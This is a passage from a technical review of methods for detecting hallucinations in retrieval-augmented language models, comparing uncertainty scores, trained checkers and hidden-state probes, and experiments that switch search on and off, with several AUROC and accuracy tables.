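Asked who sings "Does He Love Me" with Reba McEntire, Gemma2-9B correctly answered Linda Davis only when given the first of three passages. The other two described McEntire's duets with other singers and led it to name those singers. The predictor learns to rank passages that lead to a right answer above those that lead to a wrong one. For a new question with five passages, the highest predicted utility among them is used as the confidence in the answer.

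The table gives AUROCs for detecting incorrect answers. RefuNQ consists of questions about things that don't exist:

| Model | Score | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | SQuAD | PopQA | RefuNQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | Perplexity | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.51 |
| Gemma2-9B | Semantic entropy | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.59 |
| Gemma2-9B | Passage utility | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
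| Llama-3.1-8B | Perplexity | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Passage utility | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.82 |

Perplexity is a reasonable signal of error in Llama-3.1-8B but close to useless on several datasets in Gemma2-9B, although both models answered the same questions with five passages from the same search system. A result for one model therefore may not hold for another. Perplexity is weak for both models on RefuNQ, where no passage can contain the answer, and passage utility helps most on that dataset.

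The predictor's main limitation is that it doesn't take the answer into account. If the model answers "Dublin" once and "Cork" once from the same passages, both answers get the same score. The score estimates how risky the question is with these passages, which is useful for deciding whether to answer but can't locate a false claim in a long reply. The predictor also needs training for each language model and each type of question. Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata counted refusals as errors, so the predictor may have partly learned to predict when the model will refuse.

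### Scoring support and truth separately

*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification* takes the opposite approach and scores individual claims. In this paper, whose full title continues *for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025) aim to detect false claims rather than unsupported ones. Their method, FRANQ, splits the probability that a claim is true into two cases:

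P(true) = P(supported) × P(true if supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true if unsupported)

FRANQ uses a separate text-comparison model, AlignScore, to estimate whether the retrieved passages support a claim. If they do, FRANQ uses an ordinary uncertainty score. If they don't, the claim presumably came from the answering model's memory, so for long answers FRANQ removes the passages from the prompt and measures the probability that model assigns to the same words.

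In an example with invented figures, the model answers "Dublin" with the tide passage. AlignScore puts the probability that the passage supports the answer at 0.05. The uncertainty score with the passage corresponds to 0.60, and the probability without it is 0.90. The result is 0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.89, so FRANQ accepts the answer as probably true although nothing in the passage supports it, as it is designed to do. But if the model copies "Cork" from the Cork passage, with a support probability of 0.95, a score of 0.90 with the passage and 0.05 without it, the result is 0.86, and FRANQ accepts a false answer because the passage supports it.

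Fadeeva and colleagues tested this weakness by having GPT-4o insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. For supported claims, they switched to the probability without the passages, which would give "Cork" a score of 0.05. FRANQ detected false answers best, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.813 (random guessing would score the share of answers that are false), but the probability without the passages reached 0.801 alone. So when the sources are unreliable, most of the benefit comes from checking the answer against the model's memory. A developer would need to suspect the sources in advance to make this switch.

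With ordinary passages, FRANQ's advantage on short answers was small. Averaged over four datasets, it scored 0.631 for Llama 3B, against 0.629 for a simple measure of agreement between sampled answers. On long answers, it scored 0.140 for the same model, against 0.117 for the best standard score. The long-answer scores are low because false claims were rare in that dataset, which covers only 76 questions. Fadeeva and colleagues calibrated FRANQ on a few hundred labelled claims, while the standard scores needed no labels.

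### Confidence stated in words

Users of commercial assistants often can't see token probabilities, but they can ask the model how confident it is. Researchers usually judge these stated confidences by their expected calibration error. They sort answers into bands by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and the share of correct answers in each band, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers. If a model states 90% confidence for every answer in a band and 60% are right, the gap is 0.30. A badly calibrated model can still rank its answers well, for example if it gives 90% to its wrong answers and 95% to its right ones.

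Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with and without search. On Natural Questions items that it got wrong in every setting, its average stated confidence was 88% closed-book, 90% when a prompt let it search, and 95% after training to use search. On HotpotQA the figures were 86%, 91% and 97%. Because each comparison used the same failed questions, the increase can't be explained by search leaving only the harder questions wrong. On mathematics problems, giving the model a tool for running code lowered its confidence in wrong answers. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to noise in search results, whereas code returns a definite result or an error. Search still raised accuracy on Natural Questions from 15.5% to 43.1%.

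The test with the most capable models is harder to interpret. Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, asked 783 factual questions of four commercial models, in experiments that a later version dates to August 2026. The models could answer with or without their built-in web search:

| Model | Accuracy without search | Accuracy with search | Calibration error without search | Calibration error with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
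| GPT-5-mini | 52% | 85% | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41% | 75% | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 | 76% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73% | 87% | 0.08 | 0.21 |

The figures don't fit Kale's conclusion that search makes the models systematically overconfident. GPT-5 got 9% of the questions wrong with search, so even if it had stated 100% confidence every time, its calibration error would have been 0.09, not the reported 0.17. The calibration error also exceeds the error rate for the other three models, though only barely for Claude Haiku 4.5. Either the models gave low confidence to many correct answers, or the calibration figures cover a different set of questions from the accuracy figures. Calibration may well have worsened, but this table doesn't establish that overconfidence was the reason.

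Controlled prompts give clearer evidence about what raises confidence. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added two passages to one that contained the answer. When the added passages were irrelevant, Llama-3.1-8B and a reasoning model of the same size stated higher confidence, and their confidence was less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. When the added passages supported a false answer, the models made more mistakes but stated about the same confidence, so calibration error rose by about a third. With ordinary search results, the average calibration error of four open models was between 0.41 and 0.58. That is very high, but without closed-book figures for comparison, it doesn't show that retrieval was responsible.

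*Reasoning Shift* (2026) isolates the effect of extra text even better. It placed the same piece of reasoning in prompts with and without additional context and asked the model how confident it was. The model reported higher average confidence with the additional context. Since the reasoning didn't change, the increase can't reflect a better answer.

But a good passage can improve calibration. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. When a Llama model's confidence was measured by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, the score was 0.127 with no passage, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages, and 0.026 when one of the ten contained the answer. Agreement between answers thus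 varied with whether there was evidence. The pattern was less clear for the confidence the model stated. With one of the paper's prompts, the Brier score for stated confidence was 0.445 with no passage, 0.139 with only irrelevant passages, and 0.208 with one good passage among nine irrelevant ones. These scores leave out refusals, which were common when every passage was irrelevant.

The results also depend on the task. *Don't Think Twice!* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro assigned the right level of confidence to 48.7% of scientific claims without search and 89.3% with it. But the model was judging how well established a published claim is, which it could look up, rather than how likely its own answer was to be right. In forecasting, *TimeSeek* (2026) found that search helped with economic and sports questions but often made no difference or did harm on politics, science and technology.

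Stated confidence can still be useful for ranking answers. In *BrowseConf* (2025), models searched the web for facts that are hard to find. Even the best model was right only 53% of the time when it stated a confidence of 90 to 94%. But hardly any answers were right when stated confidence was below 70%, and accuracy was more than twice the average when it was above 95%. A system could use this to retry its least confident answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found less support for this signal. Across four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

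### When low uncertainty is evidence of support

Low uncertainty is evidence that a passage supports an answer only if supported answers have low uncertainty more often than unsupported ones. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that with good passages, 80% of supported answers and 20% of unsupported ones fall below some perplexity threshold. Falling below the threshold then quadruples the odds that an answer is supported. If poor passages change those shares to 40% and 70%, falling below it cuts the odds by almost half. Ansari and Agrahari observed a reversal of this kind.

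Four conditions make the favourable case more likely:

- The passage contains enough information to answer the question. Otherwise, a confident answer must come from somewhere else.
- The model would have been less certain of the same answer without the passage. If "Dublin" is just as probable closed-book, its probability says nothing about the passage.
- The reply is an answer. Refusals can be highly consistent and probable, so they need separate treatment.
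- Someone has tested the score on natural errors by the same model, in answers of similar length. Perplexity worked much better in Llama-3.1-8B than in Gemma2-9B, and much better on planted errors than in RAGTruth.

The second condition suggests a detector that compares the probabilities of the answer's tokens with and without the passage. Soudani and colleagues used a version of this comparison to measure support in their correction. It slightly lowered the AUROC of semantic entropy on all three datasets, whereas MiniCheck, which takes the passage and the answer as input, raised it by 0.06 to 0.09. One reason may be that the comparison fails when memory and passage agree. The Dublin passage fully supports "Dublin", but a model that already gave that answer a high probability will hardly change its probabilities. A large change is also ambiguous, because an irrelevant passage can alter what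 the model writes.

It is therefore safer to check first whether the passage contains the answer, and to use the model's uncertainty only when it does. Even then, low uncertainty would be evidence that the passage supports the model's answer, not that the answer is true. A model that copies "Cork" from the false passage may be as certain as one that copies "Dublin" from the correct one.

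## Whether trained hallucination detectors work both with and without retrieved text

Uncertainty scores need no labelled examples, but a developer who has them can train a detector instead. Some detectors compare the text of the answer with the retrieved passage. Others, called probes, use hidden states or attention weights from a model that processes the answer. An assistant that retrieves text for some questions and answers others from memory would ideally have one detector that works for both.

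### Checkers that compare the answer with a passage

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, define a checker as a function of a document D and a claim c, usually one sentence of the answer:

M(D, c) = 1 if D supports c, and 0 if it does not

In practice the checker gives a score, and the user picks a threshold. If there are several documents, only one needs to support the claim.

The training examples require the checker to combine information from different sentences. GPT-3.5 split a claim into single facts. For each fact, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support it only when combined, then a document containing all of these sentences. For Boland, one sentence might say she was born in the city where Trinity College stands, and the other that Trinity College is in Dublin. Leaving out either sentence gives a similar document that no longer supports "Boland was born in Dublin". A 770-million-parameter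 model trained on 14,000 synthetic examples and 21,000 existing ones matched GPT-4 on a collection of ten datasets at a four-hundredth of the cost.

*LettuceDetect* (Kovács and Recski, 2025) presents a model trained on RAGTruth that takes the passage, question and answer together and gives each answer token a probability of being unsupported. It then joins neighbouring tokens above 0.5 into spans. Given the Dublin passage and the answer "Dublin, in 1971", it should flag only the year.

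Both checkers take only text as input, so they can be used on answers from any model, but they need a passage to check the answer against. An empty document supports nothing, so a perfect checker would give every closed-book answer the same score, true or false, and its AUROC would be 0.5. Tang and colleagues describe a workaround, which is to search for documents after the model answers and check the answer against them.

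### Probes trained on hidden states

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes mainly on long closed-book answers full of names, dates and citations, with some short answers to quiz questions. For the long answers, Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web for each name or date and labelled it as hallucinated if it could not verify it. The labels therefore measure factual accuracy rather than agreement with a supplied passage. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In texts with planted errors, the procedure caught 81% of the errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

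The simplest version of the probe computes a risk for each token from its hidden state h at a late layer:

risk = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. For example, with the invented values h = (2, −1), w = (1.5, 0.5) and b = −1, the sum is 1.5 and the risk is 0.82. A name's risk is the highest risk among its tokens. On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.87, against 0.71 for an adapted form of semantic entropy. A version that also trains small additions to the model's weights (LoRA) reached 0.90.

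In *RAGognizer*, Ridder, Lessel and Schilling (2026) trained a detector to judge whether the passages in the prompt support an answer, rather than whether the answer is true. They wrote questions about facts from Wikipedia dated after 23 May 2024, too recent for the four answering models to have learned. Half of the prompts included the passage with the answer, and half included only similar passages that lacked the answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash marked the unsupported parts of each answer. The detector is a small neural network attached to the model's middle layer. They trained it jointly with LoRA additions to the model, so training also changed the model's hidden states.

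The training also changed how the model answered. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 57% of its answers before training and 13% after. Its refusals rose from 23% to 45%, close to the ideal of 50% for this set. Qwen3-4B, a newer model, hallucinated in 5.6% of its answers before training and 3.6% after.

### The same question set with and without a passage

Ridder and colleagues then ran twelve detectors on PopQA questions from a dataset called ConflictQA. The passage either agreed with what a model would be expected to remember, contradicted it, or was missing. These are some of the AUROCs for whole answers:

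| Detector | Passage agrees with memory | Passage contradicts memory | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.981 | 0.954 | 0.685 |
| LettuceDetect-large | 0.966 | 0.935 | 0.309 |
| Obeso and colleagues' probes | 0.974 | 0.851 | 0.723 |
| RAGognizer | 0.961 | 0.938 | 0.693 |
| Perplexity | 0.813 | 0.827 | 0.618 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.656 | 0.702 | 0.616 |

The checkers had to get worse without a passage, but neither scored 0.5, which is chance level. MiniCheck-7B, a larger version of the checker, is built on a language model with parametric knowledge, so it may score plausible claims higher even without a passage to check them against. LettuceDetect scored 0.309, so something in the text of the answers must have pushed its scores in the wrong direction, but the paper does not identify it. Reversing the scores would give 0.69 here, but there is no reason to expect that to work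 on other questions.

The drop in the probes' performance is more informative, because a probe can use the model's hidden states with or without a passage. If fabrication left the same trace in those states whether the model answered from a passage or from memory, removing the passage should have made little difference. Unfamiliarity with closed-book answers is not a good explanation for the results of Obeso and colleagues either, because their probes learned from such answers yet did far better with an agreeing passage than without one.

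A likelier explanation is that the task is harder without retrieved text. With the Dublin passage in the prompt, a model's hidden states only need to reflect that "Cork" doesn't match. Without it, the model has to have learned where Boland was born, and many PopQA questions are about obscure people. The middle column, where the passage contradicts the model's memory, also fits this explanation. A probe trained on truth then has two standards to apply, and Obeso and colleagues' probes lost 0.12 while RAGognizer lost 0.02.

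However, these probes used hidden states from proxy models that processed the finished answers and may not have written them. Qwen3-4B was the proxy for RAGognizer and perplexity, and Llama-3.1-8B for the other probes. If the proxy never learned Boland's birthplace, its hidden states can't show that "Cork" is wrong, even if those of the model that wrote the answer would have shown that it was guessing. This matters less when both models can use a passage, so some of the drop without one may come from using a proxy. The standard also changes, from whether the passage supports the answer to whether the answer is true. The results show that these detectors do much worse without a passage, but not how well a probe would do on its own model's closed-book answers.

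### Detectors that learn the dataset

A high AUROC can also come from features of the test that have nothing to do with hallucination. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, found this in the RAGTruth results for ReDeEP, the detector that combines attention and feed-forward scores. RAGTruth mixes three tasks, and the models hallucinate far more when they write text from structured data. Splitting the token version's results by task gave these AUROCs:

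| Model | Text from data | Questions | Summaries | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The combined figure is higher than any of its parts because it includes pairs from different tasks. A detector gets many of these pairs right just by giving structured-data answers higher scores.

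To test how well a detector could score from the type of task alone, Dubanowska and colleagues built a rule that flags every structured-data answer and nothing else. Its AUROC for Llama-2-7B was 0.71. The published precision figures imply that 123 of the 150 structured-data answers in the test were hallucinated, as were 103 of the other 300. The rule therefore catches 123 of 226 hallucinations (54%) and leaves 197 of 224 sound answers unflagged (88%), which average to 0.71. ReDeEP's AUROC of 0.73 is only slightly higher. A probe on Llama-2's hidden states could always tell which prompts contained structured data, so any detector trained on hidden states could learn the same rule.

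They also took five detectors tuned or trained on RAGTruth and tested them on answers to SQuAD questions, which also come with a passage. All five scored between 0.48 and 0.55. A linear probe trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another scored between 0.45 and 0.56.

The SQuAD test is harsher than it needed to be. RAGTruth's annotators marked unsupported text, while a language model labelled the SQuAD answers by comparing them with an answer key, so the definition of hallucination changed along with the data. The test also used the settings that had worked best on the three RAGTruth tasks combined, and choosing settings this way favours detectors that recognise the task.

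Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, looked for shortcuts across 22 methods, six datasets and twelve models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both the correct and the hallucinated answer. On HaluEval, one of the four, a control that compares only the wording of the two answers had an AUROC of 0.98. Their probe, DRIFT, which uses the differences between hidden states at four layers, scored 0.96 on HaluEval in this format but 0.62 when the model wrote its own answers.

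The other two datasets contain no such answers in the prompt. On HaluBench, DRIFT and a simpler 2023 probe called SAPLMA both scored 0.91 with Llama-3.3-70B. On RAGTruth they scored 0.47 and 0.46, no better than guessing. In a separate test, DRIFT scored 0.52 when trained on HaluBench and tested on RAGTruth, and 0.31 the other way round.

The paper reports inconsistent scores. In the text, every method scores between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the results table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The wording control scores 0.77 on HaluBench in that table but about 0.50 in a figure. If 0.77 is right, wording could explain much of the probes' success on HaluBench too.

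### Probes that process another model's answers

The near-chance scores on RAGTruth are hard to reconcile with the results in *Grounding Probes* by Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), two of whom built LettuceDetect. They used an observer, a model that processes the passage, question and finished answer but generates no text. They averaged its middle-layer hidden states over the answer's tokens, reduced the average to 512 numbers, and trained a linear classifier on 15,090 RAGTruth answers. On the 2,700 test answers, classifiers trained with four different observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.88 to 0.89. LettuceDetect-large scored 0.86 on the same answers, and averaging its scores with those of the best classifier raised the AUROC to 0.92.

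The mixture of tasks explains only a little of this. The largest observer scored 0.88 on structured data, 0.86 on questions and 0.84 on summaries when each was tested separately. Leaving one answering model out of training lowered scores by at most about 0.02.

The most obvious difference from PARALLAX is the amount of data. PARALLAX had only 500 RAGTruth answers in total and gave DRIFT 49,164 numbers for each one. A probe with so many inputs and so few examples can memorise the examples. When Rathmayr and colleagues skipped the reduction to 512 numbers, the probe on their largest observer showed this problem, scoring above 0.999 on the training answers and 0.80 on the test answers. A stronger penalty on large weights (regularisation) worked as well as the reduction. The PARALLAX result is therefore better evidence that a probe needs enough examples and a limit on its complexity than that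 hidden states carry no signal.

The observer's hidden states also contained more information about unsupported content than its stated judgement did. The same four models scored only 0.42 to 0.73 when asked directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported, though with only one, untuned prompt. The 770-million-parameter version of MiniCheck scored 0.66 on these answers, far below the 0.98 that its larger version scored on ConflictQA. MiniCheck was designed to check single sentences, and RAGTruth answers are much longer.

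An observer probe is in effect another checker. Its success, like Tan and colleagues' test on answers by GPT-4.1 mini, suggests that when there is a passage, most of the useful signal is in how well the answer matches it. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test probes on answers written without a passage, but they did train some on up to 428,619 closed-book answers labelled right or wrong. These probes scored 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth, which was 0.08 to 0.21 lower than the most similar probes trained on RAGTruth, though some other settings also differed. Learning to recognise wrong closed-book answers thus helps a probe detect unsupported answers, but is a poor substitute for training on unsupported answers.

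Transfer to HaluEval was uneven, with scores of 0.84 to 0.94 on questions, 0.68 to 0.80 on dialogue and 0.64 to 0.70 on summaries. The high scores on questions may not come entirely from recognising a lack of support, given what Hussain and Kantarcioglu found about HaluEval's wording.

### Probes compared with trained judges

If the signal is mainly in the text, a language model trained to judge the text directly should do at least as well as a probe. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, compared the two using the same base model, Qwen3-4B. On RAGTruth the probes used its hidden states for answers by other models. On SQuAD 2.0, Qwen3-4B had written the answers itself. The table gives AUROCs:

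| Detector | RAGTruth, questions | RAGTruth, summaries | RAGTruth, text from data | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, untrained | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-4B as judge, trained | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.4-mini as judge, untrained | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Best combination of uncertainty scores | – | – | – | 0.69 |

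The trained judge performed best in every test, including on SQuAD 2.0, where the probe had access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers. Any advantage from those states was therefore too small to make up for a weaker detector. Parchiev and colleagues left out uncertainty scores for RAGTruth because they would have come from a proxy model, but the same objection applies to the perplexity scores in the ConflictQA test.

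They also used detectors to decide when an assistant with a searchable memory should answer. One judge checked whether the question could be answered from the retrieved notes, and another checked the answer against those notes. The assistant's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 62% to 79%, but it abstained on 36% of questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 62% to about 51%.

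All of these tests supplied some retrieved or given text. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) covers both settings, with 16 detectors, 17 datasets and answers written by the models whose internals the detectors use. The supervised detectors were trained on part of each dataset and tested on the rest. Across four Llama and Qwen3 models, SAPLMA's AUROC was 0.74 to 0.81 on question answering and 0.70 to 0.78 on RAGTruth prompts. MIND, which also uses hidden states, scored 0.75 to 0.78 on question answering. On RAGTruth it ranged from 0.63 in Llama-3.2-3B to 0.84 in Qwen3-14B, so the better detector depended on the model.

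A probe can therefore be moderately useful in either setting if it is trained for that setting. But these figures don't isolate the effect of including a passage, because the question-answering average combines closed-book sets such as TriviaQA with sets that include a passage, such as SQuAD. The study also didn't test whether a detector trained in one setting works in the other. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers, mostly by comparing them with answer keys, and the scores exclude abstentions.

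### Attention with a passage, hidden states without one

A developer might still hope to choose the right signal for each setting. Attention could matter more when the model has a passage to draw on, and hidden states when it has to recall a fact. Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection*, provide a partial test. Their detector, CHARM, treats attention as a network linking tokens, as Jalilifard and colleagues do. A neural network passes information along the links, so it can learn patterns such as the lookback ratio without anyone specifying them. One version uses attention only, and another adds the hidden states of a layer. They compared both with linear probes on hidden states:

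| Test | Passage or article | Attention only | Attention and hidden states | Best linear probe on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Yes | 0.748 | 0.722 | 0.730 |
| News summaries | Yes | 0.754 | 0.709 | 0.713 |
| Movies (recall of facts) | No | 0.803 | 0.797 | 0.770 |
| WinoBias (whom a pronoun refers to) | No | 0.704 | 0.778 | 0.766 |
| Mathematics | No | 0.765 | 0.808 | 0.781 |

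With a passage, attention alone worked best, and adding hidden states made the detector worse. Frasca and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers led it to learn accidental patterns. Hidden states did help on WinoBias and mathematics, but neither task depends mainly on recalling facts, so those gains don't clearly support the proposed division. On Movies, the only test of closed-book factual recall, the two versions of CHARM were about equal, and attention alone beat the linear probe. Binkowski and colleagues also found that attention can predict errors without a passage.

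The comparison between settings is also loose, because the tests with a passage used Llama-2-7B-chat and scored single tokens, while those without one used Mistral-7B-instruct and scored whole answers. Transfer was weak even between the two tests with a passage. CHARM had an AUROC of 0.64 when trained on questions and tested on summaries, and 0.66 in the reverse direction. Testing whether the useful signal moves from attention to hidden states would require giving one model the same factual questions with and without a passage, and training both kinds of detector on its answers in each setting.

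## Experiments that switch retrieval on and off

To test whether retrieval prevents hallucinations, researchers ask a model the same questions twice, once from memory alone and once with retrieved text or a search tool, and compare the answers. The results depend on what they measure, because retrieval can change how often a model answers as well as how often it is right.

### Accuracy and errors can rise together

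Suppose a model gets the same 100 questions in both settings (the figures are invented):

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without retrieval | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| With retrieval | 70 | 25 | 5 |

Accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, but the model also gives 25 wrong answers instead of 20, because it attempts 35 more questions and doesn't get them all right. Among the questions it attempts, the share of wrong answers falls from 20 in 60 (33%) to 25 in 95 (26%). A researcher could truthfully report either that retrieval increased the number of errors by a quarter or that it cut the error rate among attempts by about a fifth. The number of wrong answers matters most to someone who acts on every answer, while the rate among attempts matters more to someone deciding whether to trust an answer they already have.

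Accuracy alone doesn't show either figure. Kalai and colleagues give an example from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. Their accuracy is similar, but o4-mini gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Comparing a model with and without search on accuracy alone could miss the same kind of difference.

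### Human ratings of chatbots in 2021

In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, an early source for the claim in its title, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) trained versions of BART, the generator in the original RAG system, to talk about Wikipedia topics with and without a search. Researchers from the same lab then rated 100 replies per version, on topics that did not appear in the training conversations. They found factual errors in 68.2% of replies without retrieval and in 7.9% to 21.5% with it, depending on the design. When the search supplied 25 documents instead of 5, the error rate rose from 17.0% to 21.5% in one design and from 7.9% to 19.8% in another.

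These ratings count replies that contain false claims. Raters could mark a reply as unclear, but had no separate category for replies that declined to answer.

The version without retrieval probably hallucinated more than necessary because of its training data. The people who wrote the training conversations had Wikipedia text in front of them, so their replies were full of details. A model that learns to imitate those replies without seeing the text also learns to state details it has no basis for. In one reply, the version without retrieval gave 1931 as the birth year of the footballer Thierry Henry, who was born in 1977. Developers train today's assistants differently, and those assistants sometimes decline to answer, so the size of this drop in hallucination is a poor guide to how much search reduces theirs.

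### Short factual questions with search on and off

The four commercial models that Kale tested were 14 to 33 percentage points more accurate with their built-in web search turned on. All 783 questions were about facts from before the models' training ended, so the models could in principle have answered from memory. Kale counted an answer as right if it matched an accepted answer, and the main results do not separate refusals from wrong answers. Some of the gain could come from refusals that became right answers, so the figures don't measure how much false answers fell.

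A second table in the paper seems to address this by listing how many answers search corrected and how many it spoiled, but it doesn't fit the accuracy figures. For GPT-5, the table covers 655 questions, of which the model got 237 right closed-book. An overall closed-book accuracy of 76% would require about 591 right answers, so the model would have needed 354 more from only 128 remaining questions.

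Kale also found that accuracy was lower when a model searched more. GPT-5-mini was right 94% of the time when it didn't search, 86% after one search and 65% after two. Kale suggests that unnecessary searches can do harm. A simpler explanation is that the model chose to search more often on questions it found hard.

Accuracy with search on also depends on how the system searches, so a result for one search system may not hold for another. On 288 questions about facts that had changed since training, such as who holds an office, the models answered 61% to 71% correctly with their built-in search. When Kale instead gave the same models a summary of the top two Google results, they answered 85% to 91% correctly.

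Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026), in *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, counted abstentions separately. They used news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025 to write 200 multiple-choice questions about events that, as far as they know, happened after the models' training ended. One asks which precious metal fell by 3,900 rupees per 10 grams in New Delhi. Every question had a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer", which counted as an abstention. The table gives percentages of questions. The closed-book figures for wrong answers follow from the number of questions each model attempted and its accuracy on them:

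| Model | Off: right | Off: wrong | Off: abstained | On: right | On: wrong | On: abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 37 | 14 | 50 | 83 | 3.5 | 14 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 24 | 6.5 | 70 | 83 | 1.5 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 | 9.5 | 59 | 59 | 8 | 33 |
| Mistral Small | 39 | 18 | 43 | 42 | 11 | 47 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 5 | 77 | 26 | 4 | 70 |

GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast did not show the trade-off in the invented example. With search, they abstained far less and still gave about three quarters fewer wrong answers. Gemini and Claude gave two or three fewer wrong answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

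The smaller gains partly reflect how the products used search. Mistral Small searched on only 39 of 191 questions and got 38 of them right. Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to search on 124 questions but abstained on 79 of them. Pathirage and Srijomkwan suspect that these abstentions came from their own test code, which cut off the model's output after 100 tokens and used a second step to extract the answer.

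These questions suit search unusually well because the answers were in recent news but not in the models' training data. Many were also easy to guess. Models that attempted them without search chose the right option 69% to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among four answers. On another 200 questions about widely known facts, all five models scored at least 98.5% without search, so search could raise their scores by at most 1.5 percentage points.

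### When the training data are known

When a model answers a question wrongly from memory, researchers usually can't tell whether the fact was missing from its training data or the model failed to recall it. Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) could separate the two in *NanoKnow* because they used nanochat, a family of small models whose training text is public. They searched its 97 million documents and found a passage that answered the question for 66% of Natural Questions and 71% of SQuAD.

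Answering from memory, a model with 1.9 billion parameters was right on 0.8% of the Natural Questions items whose answers were missing from the training text, compared with 20% of the items whose answers were in it. In the two larger model sizes, accuracy from memory was also more than twice as high for answers found in more than 50 documents as for answers found in at most 5.

Gu and colleagues then gave the models about 200 words surrounding the answer, taken from the training text itself. These are the accuracies on Natural Questions items whose answers were in the training text, as judged by another language model:

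| Parameters | Closed-book | With the answer passage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 billion | 0.5–1.4% | 1.6–2.3% |
| 1.9 billion | 22–23% | 48–49% |
| 2.2 billion | 27–28% | 52–53% |

A passage can therefore help even when the model has already trained on it, because seeing a fact in training doesn't guarantee recall. With retrieval, the larger models gained about 25 percentage points in accuracy and the smallest gained about 1, because the smallest could hardly answer a question even with the answer in the prompt. Gu and colleagues say that smaller models benefit more, but they base this on the ratio of accuracy with retrieval to accuracy without it, which was roughly two at every size and highest in the smallest models.

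Memory also seems to help when the model is given a passage. With the original SQuAD passages in the prompt, the best model correctly answered 78% of questions whose answers were in its training text and 74% of the others. But facts that appear on many web pages may be easier to ask about and understand, which could explain the difference even if memory doesn't help.

The accuracies in this study do not distinguish wrong answers from refusals. The researchers also selected passages that contained the answer, so the results reflect what a very good search could achieve. When a 1.9-billion-parameter model was given only a passage that lacked the answer, its accuracy on Natural Questions was 19.4%, slightly below its closed-book accuracy of 22.6%.

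### Lookups and exam questions about dangerous goods

For a specialised subject, the gain from search can depend on whether the answer is on an open web page. Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, tested models on the rules for shipping hazardous cargo. The tests included 485 questions whose answers are entries in a standard list, such as the official shipping name of substance UN0004 (ammonium picrate), and 520 multiple-choice questions from exams for people who pack, load or ship such goods.

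They compared search on and off in three models, with step-by-step reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. The scores are percentages, weighted by how important experts consider each topic or list entry:

| Model | List entries: off | List entries: on | Exam: off | Exam: on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 32.2 | 81.9 | 53.6 | 53.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67.9 | 87.8 | 65.9 | 72.2 |
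| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 | 69.3 | 57.9 | 51.0 |

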